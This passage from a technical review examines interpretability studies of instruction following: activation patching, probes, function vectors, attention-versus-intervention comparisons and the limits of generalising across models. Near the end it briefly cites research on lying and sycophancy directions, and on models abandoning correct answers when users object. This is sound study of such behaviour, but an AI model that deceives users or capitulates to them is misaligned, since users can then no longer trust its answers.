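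The researchers saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token, then ran the query without the instruction, with a filler token in front of it. At one or two layers, they replaced the filler token's stream with the saved one. If the model could then produce the right answer, the saved stream must have contained usable information about the instruction. The causal mask guarantees that this information doesn't depend on the query.

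The main measure was the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it is the most likely token, 0.5 if it is second and 0.1 if it is tenth. On four simple tasks about adjectives and animals, the best patch in each of the three 1-billion-parameter models raised the average reciprocal rank by 0.04 to 0.17. On two harder tasks, counting objects and interpreting indirect replies, no patch raised it measurably in any of these models. The token's stream thus contains some of the instruction, but copying it is a poor substitute for giving the model the instruction. In a normal run, later tokens can also attend to every other word of the instruction.

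Some of the gain may not be specific to the task. One instruction asks whether an animal can fly and ends with "Print 'yes' or 'no'." A digest containing only the permitted answers would raise the rank of both words. Patching from another yes-or-no instruction could measure how much of the gain comes from the answer format alone.

### Pairs of layers

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that patching some pairs of layers together had a larger effect than the sum of patching each layer alone, which they call superadditivity. The table gives the average rise in reciprocal rank for three examples from the 1B models, with layers counted from 0. Where a layer is missing from the published list of the ten strongest patches, the table gives an upper limit for its effect.

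| Model and task | One layer alone | Other layer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, whether an animal can fly | Layer 4: at most 0.05 | Layer 8: at most 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Supervised, antonyms | Layer 3: 0.14 | Layer 14: at most 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Preference-trained, antonyms | Layer 0: 0.10 | Layer 3: 0.11 | 0.07 |

The base model's result is a clear case of superadditivity. In the preference-trained model, patching both layers was worse than patching either one.

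The design helps explain why patching two layers can work better than patching one. The layer 8 patch overwrites the filler's whole stream, so the layer 4 patch matters only through what other positions read from the filler before layer 8. If only layer 4 is patched, no more information from the instruction can reach the filler, because the instruction's other words are missing. Patching only layer 8 means that other positions read an uninformative filler in the earlier layers. The query's tokens may need early information from the instruction to use what they read later.

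Reciprocal rank can also make effects look superadditive when the effects on the logit simply add up. Suppose each patch alone adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and lifts that answer from rank 20 to rank 5, while both patches together add 4 and lift it to rank 1. The reciprocal rank then rises by 0.15 for each patch alone and by 0.95 for both. In the published results, the combined effect on the logit is sometimes less than the sum of the separate effects. For the indirect replies, patching layer 0 of the base model raised the logit by 0.93, patching layer 1 raised it by 0.98, and patching both raised it by only 1.02.

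The published tests don't support Bigoulaeva and colleagues' claim that superadditivity was statistically significant for all models and tasks. Each sample scored 1 if the joint effect was at least as large as the sum of the separate effects and 0 if not, so ties counted in favour. The published t-values match a comparison of the average score with 50 instead of 0.5, which makes any result look highly significant. For example, layers 12 and 14 of the supervised 1B model have a t-value of −4,999 for counting objects. With 100 samples, this comparison gives that value if the joint effect equalled or exceeded the sum in only one sample.

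Testing layers 4 and 8 separately would have missed most of their combined effect, so even this one case is a reason to be cautious about studies that test one layer at a time. Ablation has the same problem when layers are redundant. It is still unclear how common such pairs are, and a corrected test on logits would be a good first step toward finding out.

### Do these states select later circuits?

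Bigoulaeva and colleagues also generated 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the last token's residual stream. Accuracy exceeded 98% for all eight tasks both before and after instruction training, so that training doesn't create the separation between tasks. The rewordings of one instruction probably share words such as "animal" or "antonym", so the probe may be detecting the instruction's topic rather than a representation of what to do.

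Their main claim about mechanism is that these states act as circuit selectors, sending the query through different later heads depending on the task. They traced paths from the prompt to the answer in the 1B models and kept those that placed the right answer among the 100 most likely tokens. For most tasks, more of these paths started at the instruction's last token than at any other token. For the flying question, the most paths started at the full stop after its first sentence, by which point the instruction is complete except for the answer format.

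The number of possible paths is enormous, so the main analysis follows only the token with the largest attention weight for each head. This leaves out the token a head attends to second most, even if that token has a much longer value vector. It also favours attention sinks, and it doesn't trace why a head attended where it did. A state that selects later circuits would have to work largely by influencing where heads attend.

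The evidence for selection is that different tasks used nearly the same heads in the early layers and different heads in the late ones. Smaller runs followed the two most attended tokens instead of one. The overlap between the heads found with one token and with two, where 1 means identical sets, was 0.81 to 0.91 in layers 0 and 1 but only 0.24 to 0.48 in layers 14 and 15. The claim depends mainly on the late heads, and these changed most with the number of tokens followed, which is an arbitrary setting.

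The late heads could also differ because the tasks have different answers. A head that helps to write "yes" may have no role in writing "green", whatever the instruction's last token contains. The tracing did not include an intervention that could separate these explanations, such as patching the last token of the colour instruction into a run with the flying instruction and checking whether the late heads and the answer change together.

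### Task states that transfer only at the last moment

The clearest case of information that is decodable but apparently unused comes from tasks that a model infers from examples. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters up to 32 question-and-answer pairs, followed by a new question. The pairs illustrated a task, such as finding antonyms or naming capitals, with no written instruction and the same "Q:" and "A:" labels for every task.

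They saved the stream at each type of label token and patched it onto the same token in a prompt with a new question and no examples. For each task, they first used 50 questions to find the best layer, usually near the middle of the network, and left those questions out of the test. In 12 of 14 simple tasks, patching at the colon after the last "A" restored much of the accuracy that the examples had given. In the other two, both counting tasks, it restored less than half. Patching at the other label tokens had almost no effect in most tasks.

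A linear probe nevertheless identified the task almost perfectly from all these tokens, and accuracy stayed high for a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary. The model's states therefore differed by task throughout the prompt, but almost only the state just before the answer could make a new run perform the task when patched in. Li and colleagues call this just-in-time processing. When a prompt combined several unrelated subtasks, patching the state at the colon helped with only the first one. States that helped with the later subtasks formed at the commas just before their answers.

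A patch at "Q" may fail because the stream there lacks the information needed to perform the task, or because later positions don't read that information from "Q". Li and colleagues also patched states from other label tokens onto the final colon, and some of these states partly restored the task, so those tokens must contain some usable information that the model doesn't normally read from them. The team patched only one token in one layer at a time, so they could have missed a state that works only in combination with others, as in the pair of layers in OLMo-2. The main findings also held in Qwen3 models, though some patches at "Q" partly succeeded.

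This seems to contradict the eager digests in OLMo-2, but part of the disagreement may come from how each study measured success. Li and colleagues counted only exact answers, so a patch that lifted the right word from rank 20 to rank 5 would score zero. Bigoulaeva and colleagues would record a gain of 0.15 for the same patch, close to their best results. A model could also do both, storing a rough digest at the end of the instruction and building a more effective state just before the answer. A researcher could compare the two by patching both positions in the same model, with the same prompts and the same measure.

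The comparison also mixes examples with instructions, which may rely on different parts of a model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this on about 50 simple tasks using function vectors, a way of summarising what the most important heads write at the last token of the prompt. For instructions, the procedure is:

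1. Average each head's output over prompts whose instruction the model follows correctly. This gives $\bar{a}_t^{\ell h}$ for task $t$.
2. Replace the instruction with uninformative text, insert one head's average output and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head, and select the set $A$ of the 20 heads with the largest average effect across tasks.
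4. Add up their average outputs, $v_t = \sum_{(\ell,h) \in A} \bar{a}_t^{\ell h}$, and add the result to the residual stream of a prompt without an instruction.

In the models where it worked best, the vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. An equivalent procedure that used examples instead of written instructions selected mostly different heads. The two sets of 20 shared 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Nam and colleagues, who trained gates on the heads, also found that those for instructions and examples were partly separable. The timing that Li and colleagues observed for examples may therefore not apply to written instructions.

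Function vectors show that heads at the answer position write information about the instruction that is useful for other queries. They are less useful for finding which layer carries the instruction. Davidson and colleagues added each vector about a third of the way up the model, at layer 9 of the 3B model and layer 11 of the 8B model. This depth worked badly in the base version of the 8B model. The vector can also include the output of heads above the layer where it is added, so it can supply information at an earlier layer than the unmodified model would have it.

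In the base models, heads selected only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than heads selected only for examples. After instruction training, the two groups were at almost the same depth. In OLMo-2 7B, the instruction vectors became more effective after supervised training and again after preference training. A probe can separate the instructions even in base OLMo-2 models, so this improvement suggests that training mainly changes how the model uses a distinction it already makes.

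### Formatting constraints early, meaning late

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B to predict whether a response satisfies its instruction, rather than to identify the task. Accuracy exceeded 0.9 within the first layers for character counts, word counts, JSON format and avoiding a given word. It peaked in later layers for including a given word, and for topic, sentiment, formality and toxicity. The researchers conclude that models detect structural constraints early and constraints on meaning or style late.

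Including a word and avoiding a word don't fit this explanation well, because they require the same check, yet one appears in late layers and the other in early layers. It would also be surprising if the first layers could count the words of a sentence and compare the total with the number requested. The choice of responses may have given the probes an easier cue. If a probe trained on the responses without their prompts could still predict compliance, that would reveal such a cue, because compliance shouldn't be predictable without the instruction.

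Rocchetti and Ferrara collected a fixed set of responses rather than having the models write them during the test. They made many of the failures by pairing a prompt with a response that was right for another prompt, such as a 20-word sentence for a request for five words. The curves therefore show at which layers matching and mismatched texts can be told apart from a model's states, but not at which layers the model uses the constraint to choose its own words.

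This design also undermines their finding about planning. Before the response began, the probes performed at chance, which Rocchetti and Ferrara take as evidence that models monitor constraints while writing and do little planning beforehand. But when the same prompt precedes both a right and a wrong response, the streams at the end of the prompt are identical, so a probe can't tell the two cases apart.

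Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, used the models' own replies and got the opposite result. They paired five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, with the same 100 writing tasks. They trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the reply would comply. The probe's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random compliant reply above a random non-compliant one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but close to 0.5 on new types of instruction.

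They then moved the last layer's states along the direction the probe had found:

| Model | AUROC before the reply | Compliance, unmodified | Probe's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 57% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 61% | 65% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.88 | 71% | 74% | 63% |

The direction worked better than random ones in every model, so it had some effect. But Phi-3, whose compliance was the easiest to predict, gained only three percentage points. A probe can predict failure from anything that accompanies it, such as an awkwardly worded prompt, even if that isn't the cause. Heo and colleagues found that the direction was more closely related to the wording of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or instruction.

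Their results also give little evidence for a particular depth. In three of the four models, the AUROC before the reply differed by at most 0.05 between the layers tested. The layers they call early were layer 14 of 32 and layer 16 of 40, so they did not test the first third of the network. The AUROC in the table comes from these early layers, but they steered the model in the last layer. Steering each layer separately, with random directions as a control, would show whether compliance depends on this direction more at some depths than at others.

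## Whether attention weights predict what matters

An attention profile takes one run of the model per prompt, while an intervention takes another run for every layer or head tested. Profiles would save many runs if the parts of a model that attend most to an instruction were also the parts it depends on. Researchers can check this only by measuring attention and importance in the same model on the same inputs. Two groups did so in 2019 with models simpler than transformers, and their results started a dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

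### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models with a single attention layer that classified texts or answered questions about them. In their main set-up, a recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a state $h_t$ for every word. The attention layer gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model predicts from the weighted sum:

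$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Papers at the time often explained a prediction by showing the weights as a heat map over the words. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if such explanations were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

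For the first test, they measured each word's importance by the gradient of the prediction for that word, and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted it. They compared these rankings with the ranking by attention weight using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. On posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. On average, the gradient and deletion rankings agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

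Much of the mismatch came from the recurrent network. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a layer that processes each word separately, τ rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on the film reviews, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on a question-answering task that requires two facts. A recurrent network's state at the word "waste" contains information from the rest of the review, so attention to that state isn't simply attention to the word.

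In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the states fixed and changed only the attention weights. One model had classified a film review as negative while attending strongly to "waste". Shuffling the weights 100 times changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006. An optimiser then found weights that moved the attention to other words, including "was", while the prediction stayed at 0.01. They found such alternative weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where the prediction probably depends on a few telltale words.

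Different attention weights can produce the same score. Suppose three states would contribute 2, 2 and −1 to the score if each received all the attention. The weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give a score of 1.7, though a heat map would highlight a different word in each case.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. Much as in an attention knockout, they set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models classified texts by topic or rating, with five or ten classes. In models that attended to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same both when the highest weight was removed and when a random other weight was removed instead. When only one of these removals changed the decision, it was usually that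 of the highest weight. Large weights therefore indicated importance, but only weakly.

They also removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, then did the same in order of the items' gradients. In all 16 models where a word's state takes in information from other words, the gradient order changed the decision sooner for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models where each word's state depended only on that word, attention did about as well as the gradients or better. This matches what Jain and Wallace found when they removed the recurrent network.

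Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substitute weights. A model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had made up new weights for each text separately, without a model that would produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 weights but only one output, so many combinations of weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair substitute must come from a trained model that produces such weights for all texts.

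They trained models to do this, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ the new one. The first term is small when the predictions are close, and the second rewards attention that differs from the original. On all four datasets, they found models that classified about as well as the original although their attention differed by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale that ends at 0.69. Substitutes therefore exist even under the stricter rule, but they are less extreme than the ones found text by text.

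Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the substitute weights contain as much information about the words as the original ones. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights from another model. The table shows the network's F1 scores, which measure classification quality and have a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
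|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In three of the four tasks, the substitute weights were a much worse guide than the original ones, and for film reviews they were worse than equal weights. In the anaemia task, the substitutes had stayed closer to the original. The original weights therefore identify useful words, even if the model could have reached the same predictions with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter still caution against expecting attention to give the only true account of how a model reached its decision.

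In one of their checks, which needs no new training method, they fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. This hardly reduced the F1 score on two news datasets. On one, it fell from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model doesn't need its attention weights for a task, we can't use that task to test whether the weights explain anything.

### What carries over to transformers

Mixed states are at least as serious a problem in a transformer, because every layer after the first attends to streams that already mix information from different tokens. Transformers also have redundant layers and heads, so removing one can leave the output unchanged, just as removing the highest attention weight leaves most decisions unchanged.

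The substitute weights are less of a concern in transformers. In the 2019 models, the weighted sum went straight to the final classifier, so any two sets of weights that produced the same score were interchangeable. A transformer head adds a whole vector to the residual stream, and many later heads and feed-forward layers use it. Two sets of weights whose outputs match along one direction can still differ along others in ways that affect later layers. Serrano and Smith listed multi-head self-attention among the cases they hadn't tested, and noted that lower layers might behave differently from the last one.

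Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to knockouts, since a blocked head has weights that the model would never compute by itself. But a knockout only tests whether a trained model depends on a link, and blocking other links controls for the unusual weights.

The 2019 papers examined which words matter within one layer, whereas a search for the layers that carry an instruction compares the attention that different layers give to the same tokens. A model's attention weights could rank words poorly but layers well, or the reverse.

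A short calculation shows what to expect. Suppose a head at the answer position has an attention mass of $m$ on the instruction. Let $v_S$ be the average vector it copies from the instruction tokens, weighted by attention, and $v_R$ the average it copies from all other tokens. Its output is $m v_S + (1-m) v_R$. Blocking the instruction and rescaling the other weights leaves only $v_R$, so the output changes by

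$$m\,(v_R - v_S)$$

The immediate effect of a knockout is therefore proportional to the attention mass. If two heads have the same two averages but masses of 0.02 and 0.6, blocking the instruction changes the first head's output by a thirtieth as much as the second's. So the method itself creates some correlation between attention and knockout effects. But a head with a high mass may copy nearly the same vector from the instruction as from the other tokens, and the difference may have little effect on later layers.

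Ablation has no such built-in link to attention. It replaces the head's whole output, so a head that never attends to the instruction can have a large ablation effect.

### Attention and knockouts in the Laya encoder

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) applies attention profiles, knockouts and ablations to Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya has 28 layers, numbered from 0, with 16 heads each. Its input contains the question, the options and the text. Each option consists of a marker token, a short name and a description, such as "billing" followed by a sentence about what counts as a billing matter. Two small extra layers and a scoring network then compute one score for each marker.

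The description states the rule that the model should apply, but Laya often chooses by the name instead. To measure this, Khan and colleagues moved every name to the next option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name and the wrong description. v1, a version they had trained further, did this on 58.8% of 951 questions, and on 66.9% of the 320 questions they used for interventions.

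Each knockout stopped the markers from attending to particular tokens across four consecutive layers. The table compares the results for layers 14 to 17 with the markers' normal attention to the same tokens, averaged over all heads and layers.

| Tokens hidden from the markers | Normal attention | Choices that followed the moved name | Accuracy with names in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.9% | 90.3% |
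| Option's own name and colon | 8.2% | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Option's own description | 3.7% | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Question | 24.9% | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| Text and closing separator | 23.1% | 67.5% | 90.3% |

Blocking attention to the two groups that received the most had almost no effect, while blocking it to the two that received the least had large effects. In the middle layers, the question received 27.4% of the markers' attention, but blocking that attention in any window changed the share of name-based choices by at most 2.8 percentage points. The attention weights also did not show that names and descriptions have opposite effects.

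The knockouts show that the markers don't need to read the question or the text directly, but not that the model ignores either one. Hiding the text from the markers in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.3%. No model could classify a text that well without reading it, so the information must have reached the markers another way. The names and descriptions can act as relay tokens, taking in the information and passing it on, and the two extra layers after the encoder can also move it. Information from the question could reach the markers by the same routes.

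### Good at layers, poor at heads?

Attention helped identify the layers that mattered for only one group of tokens, the option's own name. Khan and colleagues compared 13 windows of four layers and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between attention to the name and the effect of blocking it. The windows overlap by two layers, as they point out, so they provide less evidence than 13 separate measurements would. Only seven windows fit into 28 layers without overlap, and with seven points a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

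In their single-layer results, attention to the name was highest in layers 5, 6, 13, 16, 17 and 20, averaging 12.3% compared with 3.5% in the other layers. Blocking the name in one layer at a time reduced name-based choices by at least five points only in layers 13, 16, 17 and 20. High attention therefore identified all four layers where blocking had this effect, but also layers 5 and 6, where it did not.

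No window within layers 0 to 7 had an effect of more than 0.6 points, even though two of these layers attended strongly to the name. Khan and colleagues used activation patching to copy marker states from a run with the names in place into a run with the names moved. This had almost no effect before layer 13, but after layer 16 it restored at least 70% of the right description's lead. This suggests that the marker states took in information from the names again in the middle layers, and that this later information determined the answer, whatever they had taken in earlier.

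The early reading in layers 5 and 6 might still serve as a weak backup. Blocking the name in layers 14 to 17 left 16.2% of choices following it, while blocking it in all layers left 3.8%. Other layers must account for the difference, and blocking the name in layers 5 and 6 as well as 14 to 17 would show whether those two contribute.

The correlation disappeared for single heads. Across all 448 heads, the rank correlation between a head's attention to the name and the effect of ablating it was 0.01. Khan and colleagues conclude that attention is a fair guide to which layers matter but a poor guide to which heads do.

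But the two comparisons used different interventions and measured different outcomes. For the layers, they blocked only the links from the markers to the names. For the heads, they replaced a head's entire output, at every position, with an average. One outcome was the share of name-based choices, and the other was the gap between the scores of the two competing options. This mismatch could by itself explain part of the contrast, but the paper doesn't list it as a limitation.

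Four of the heads show how varied the cases are:

| Head | Attention to the option's own name | Drop in the name's lead after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 3 | 71.8% | 3.81 (largest) |
| Layer 15, head 4 | 0.0% | 3.70 |
| Layer 0, head 5 | 0.0% | 2.62 |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 74.8% (highest) | Not among the 20 largest |

The second and third heads never attend to the name at the marker, so knocking out that link would not change them. They may prepare information that other heads use, or process the name after another head has brought it in. The first and last heads are in the same layer and attend to the name almost equally, but only one has a large effect.

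A correlation over all heads also gives a lot of weight to heads that hardly matter. Only 21 of the 448 heads changed the average score gap by more than one logit when ablated, so the order of the rest is largely noise. Attention is somewhat informative at the top of the ranking. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, four gave the name more than half of their attention. Only 21 heads in the whole model gave it more than 30%, so 20 heads chosen at random would include about one of them. But the other 16 heads in the top 20 gave the name at most 2.4%, and a search based on attention would have missed them all.

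A fairer test would block the link from marker to name in one head at a time and measure the same outcome as in the layer tests. The effects might be small, because the reading is spread over many heads. When Khan and colleagues ablated the ten heads with the largest effects, name-based choices fell only from 75.0% to 66.9% on the two sets of options they had not used to select the heads. Blocking the links in four layers reduced name-based choices to 19.4% on the same questions.

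### The same profile with different behaviour

A profile can also stay nearly the same while the model's behaviour changes. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples in which some names were meaningless or belonged to other descriptions, so that only the description was reliable. This version followed a moved name on 10.9% of questions, compared with 58.8% for v1. Attention to the name followed nearly the same pattern across layers in both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

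The knockouts showed that the new version still read the names, but the descriptions outweighed them. When Khan and colleagues hid the descriptions from the markers in layers 14 to 17, the share of name-based choices on the smaller sample rose from 11.2% to 55.9%. The two profiles alone would have given no sign that the training had worked.

Before the experiments, the team wrote down twelve numerical predictions based on the input format and on what researchers know about similar encoders. Nine failed. For example, they expected the markers to read the names in layers 0 to 7, with little effect after layer 15. They also expected ten heads to account for at least half of the total effect, but the share was 29%. The profile, which has four of its six peaks in layers 13 to 20, would have predicted the location better. No outside party recorded when the team wrote the predictions, but they are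 unlikely to have made up a list afterward with so many failures.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to instructions in a chat model. Laya is an encoder, so its representation of an option's name can include information from the text that follows, which a decoder's mask would prevent. The inputs averaged only 101 tokens, and one language model wrote all the questions, which covered only four sets of options. Khan and colleagues also report the correlations only for the name, although the description is the part of the input most like an instruction.

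### Two comparisons in language models

*LayerCake* also averaged attention over a set of factual questions in Llama 2 7B, a decoder, and found the same pattern as in the earlier plot for a single question. Punctuation received the most attention in layers 0 to 4. Attention to content words rose in layers 5 to 16, fell in layers 17 to 27 and rose again in the last four. The paper then divided the model into four stages at these boundaries and hid one type of token in one stage at a time, while the model chose the most plausible continuation of a text.

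Hiding function words did the least harm and hiding punctuation did more, in line with their shares of attention. But the punctuation group includes the start marker, an attention sink. Hiding it makes nearly idle heads start copying from other tokens, so the damage may come from this extra copying rather than from losing the information in the punctuation. Hiding the start marker and the other punctuation separately would show which is the cause.

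The attention and intervention results match less well by layer. Content words received increasing attention in layers 5 to 16, but the paper reports that interventions in the first five layers generally did the most damage. McGrath and colleagues also found large effects from ablating early layers, so the damage may not be specific to instructions.

The profile was a better guide for improving the model's output. *LayerCake* compares the original model with the disturbed one and favours words that the disturbance makes less likely. The table shows the scores on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, on which the unmodified model scores 34.18.

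| Layers | Content words hidden | Punctuation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 31.01 | 36.20 |
| 5 to 16 | 37.72 | 32.25 |
| 17 to 27 | 29.49 | 24.18 |
| 28 to 31 | 29.24 | 25.82 |

For each type of token, the stage that the paper had picked from the attention profile scored best, and it was the only one that beat the unmodified model. However, the profile and the scores come from the same set of questions, so the match might be weaker on new ones. The scores also measure how useful a disturbance is for correcting the model, not how much the model depends on the blocked link.

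The second comparison comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. It compares cases in which the model obeyed with cases in which it used the word anyway. When the model chose its next word, attention was almost identical in both. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, the word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases.

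These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could miss a difference in a few heads. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, one head that moved 0.3 of its attention to "Do not" would raise the overall average by only 0.0003. Average attention therefore doesn't predict obedience in this test, but attention in some individual head might.

### When a profile is a good guide

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recommends using attention plots to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. The studies above suggest which hypotheses are worth testing.

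An attention profile is most useful for ruling out layers where the answer position draws directly on the instruction. If every head in a layer gives the instruction only a tiny share of its attention from the answer position, blocking that attention changes the layer's output very little. This check requires the maximum over heads, because a mean can hide a single head that attends strongly to the instruction. Tokens that relay the instruction to the answer position need their own profile, and the layer may still matter for processing information that earlier layers brought in.

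High attention is a reason to test a layer when layers are compared on the same tokens. In Laya, the six layers with the most attention to the name include every layer that has a sizeable effect on its own. Comparing attention between different groups of tokens would have led a researcher to test the question and the text, where direct attention made no difference. Attention sinks add to this problem in a decoder, and weighting attention by the size of the copied vectors only partly corrects it.

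Using attention weights to choose which layers to test saves only a modest amount of compute, because testing all 28 or 32 one at a time takes little. The saving would be much larger for the hundreds of heads, but attention weights have so far been worse at predicting which heads matter than which layers do. A reasonable compromise is to test every layer with a knockout first, then examine individual heads in the layers that matter, including heads that put no attention on the instruction.

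Attention profiles don't explain well why one model obeys an instruction and another doesn't, or why the same model obeys only some of the time. Two versions of Laya had almost the same profile but responded very differently to moved names, and average attention to a prohibition was the same whether or not the model obeyed it.

Researchers can check an attention profile on their own model before relying on it. They can pick a few layers with high attention to the instruction and a few with low attention, block the same links in each, and compare the effects on prompts that the model normally obeys. If blocking has as much effect in the low-attention layers, the profile is a poor predictor of which layers matter in that model.

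## How far a finding about layers carries to other models

Developers who can't test their own model have to rely on results from other models. People often generalize these results to all transformers, with statements such as "the middle layers handle instructions", but the researchers have usually examined only one to five models.

### What agreement between a few models shows

If attention to the instruction peaked in a random quarter of the network in each of three models, the probability that all three peaks would fall in the same quarter would be $4 \times (1/4)^3 = 1/16$, so such agreement is moderate evidence against chance. If "middle" means the middle half of the network, the probability that three random peaks all fall there is 1/8.

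Ruling out chance doesn't show how common the pattern is in other models. If a share $p$ of all models has it, $n$ models drawn at random will all show it with a probability of $p^n$. At 95% one-sided confidence, the lowest share compatible with $n$ out of $n$ is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Models tested, all with the pattern | Lowest compatible share of all models |
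|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

A single exception makes a large difference. If four of five models show the pattern, the limit is 34% instead of 55%.

The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but models of one family share training data and design. A standard correction for clustered samples replaces $n$ with an effective number,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

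where $m$ is the number of models per family and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two models from the same family. With an invented correlation of 0.5, ten models from two families count as about 3.3 models, and the limit falls from 74% to about 41%.

Some models are even more closely related. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, explain that Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them to match the predictions of the 8B and 70B models. Pola and Balasubramanian found their instruction onset in the same three sizes, 1B, 3B and 8B. If the two small models inherited it from the 8B model, the three results count as only one, and one result is compatible with a share of only 5%.

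It is also unclear which population the tested models represent. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and notes that researchers have no clear principles for drawing a representative sample. In practice, they choose models they can download and run. Testing more of these models reduces the statistical uncertainty about small open models but does little to support claims about others.

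### The models behind the instruction studies

Three studies from 2026 add to the evidence on instructions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would obey the system prompt or the user when the two conflict. *Weight Patching* looks for the heads and neurons that matter for six kinds of instruction from IFEval. *Representations in Motion* compares internal directions layer by layer for tasks such as lying and sycophancy. The table lists these and the main earlier studies, with the models whose layers or heads each one examined.

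| Study | Method | Families | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sia and colleagues | Masking the prompt | GPT-Neo, BLOOM, Llama, StarCoder2 | 2.7B to 8B |
| Nam and colleagues | Gates on heads | Llama | 1B to 8B |
| Heo and colleagues | Probes, steering | Llama, Mistral, Phi | 4B to 13B |
| Rocchetti and Ferrara | Probes | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | 0.5B to 8B |
| Aleksandrov and colleagues | Attention, masking | Gemma | 2B |
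| Pola and Balasubramanian | Patching | Llama | 1B to 8B |
| Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Patching, probes | OLMo-2 | 1B and 7B |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Probes | Llama, Qwen, gpt-oss | 7B to 20B |
| *Weight Patching* | Locating heads and neurons | Llama | 3B to 13B |
| *Representations in Motion* | Comparing directions | Llama, Olmo, Qwen | 4B to 8B |

Five of the ten studies tested only one model family, and seven included an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so their agreement is partly about that one model. HIPO's attention analysis, which isn't in the table, also covered only one small model.

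Steering methods have worked in open models with 70 billion parameters or more, but they don't show which layers carry an instruction. None of the ten studies includes a leading closed model. Outsiders can't run patching or knockout tests on such a model because they can't access its internal states, but its developer could.

### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

As in blocking tests, reporting only the best of many layers can make noise look like a real effect. If a researcher tests 32 layers at the 5% level and none has a real effect, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. Results from neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem. If the position of the highest value is random, it falls in the middle half of the network half of the time.

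Aamir and Bin Adil corrected for this bias when they searched for heads whose output predicts whether a model will give up a right answer after the user objects. The correction works as follows:

1. Shuffle the outcome labels among the replies to each question.
2. Compute the AUROC of every head with the shuffled labels and keep only the highest value.
3. Repeat this 200 times.
4. Accept a head only if its real AUROC exceeds 95% of these highest values.

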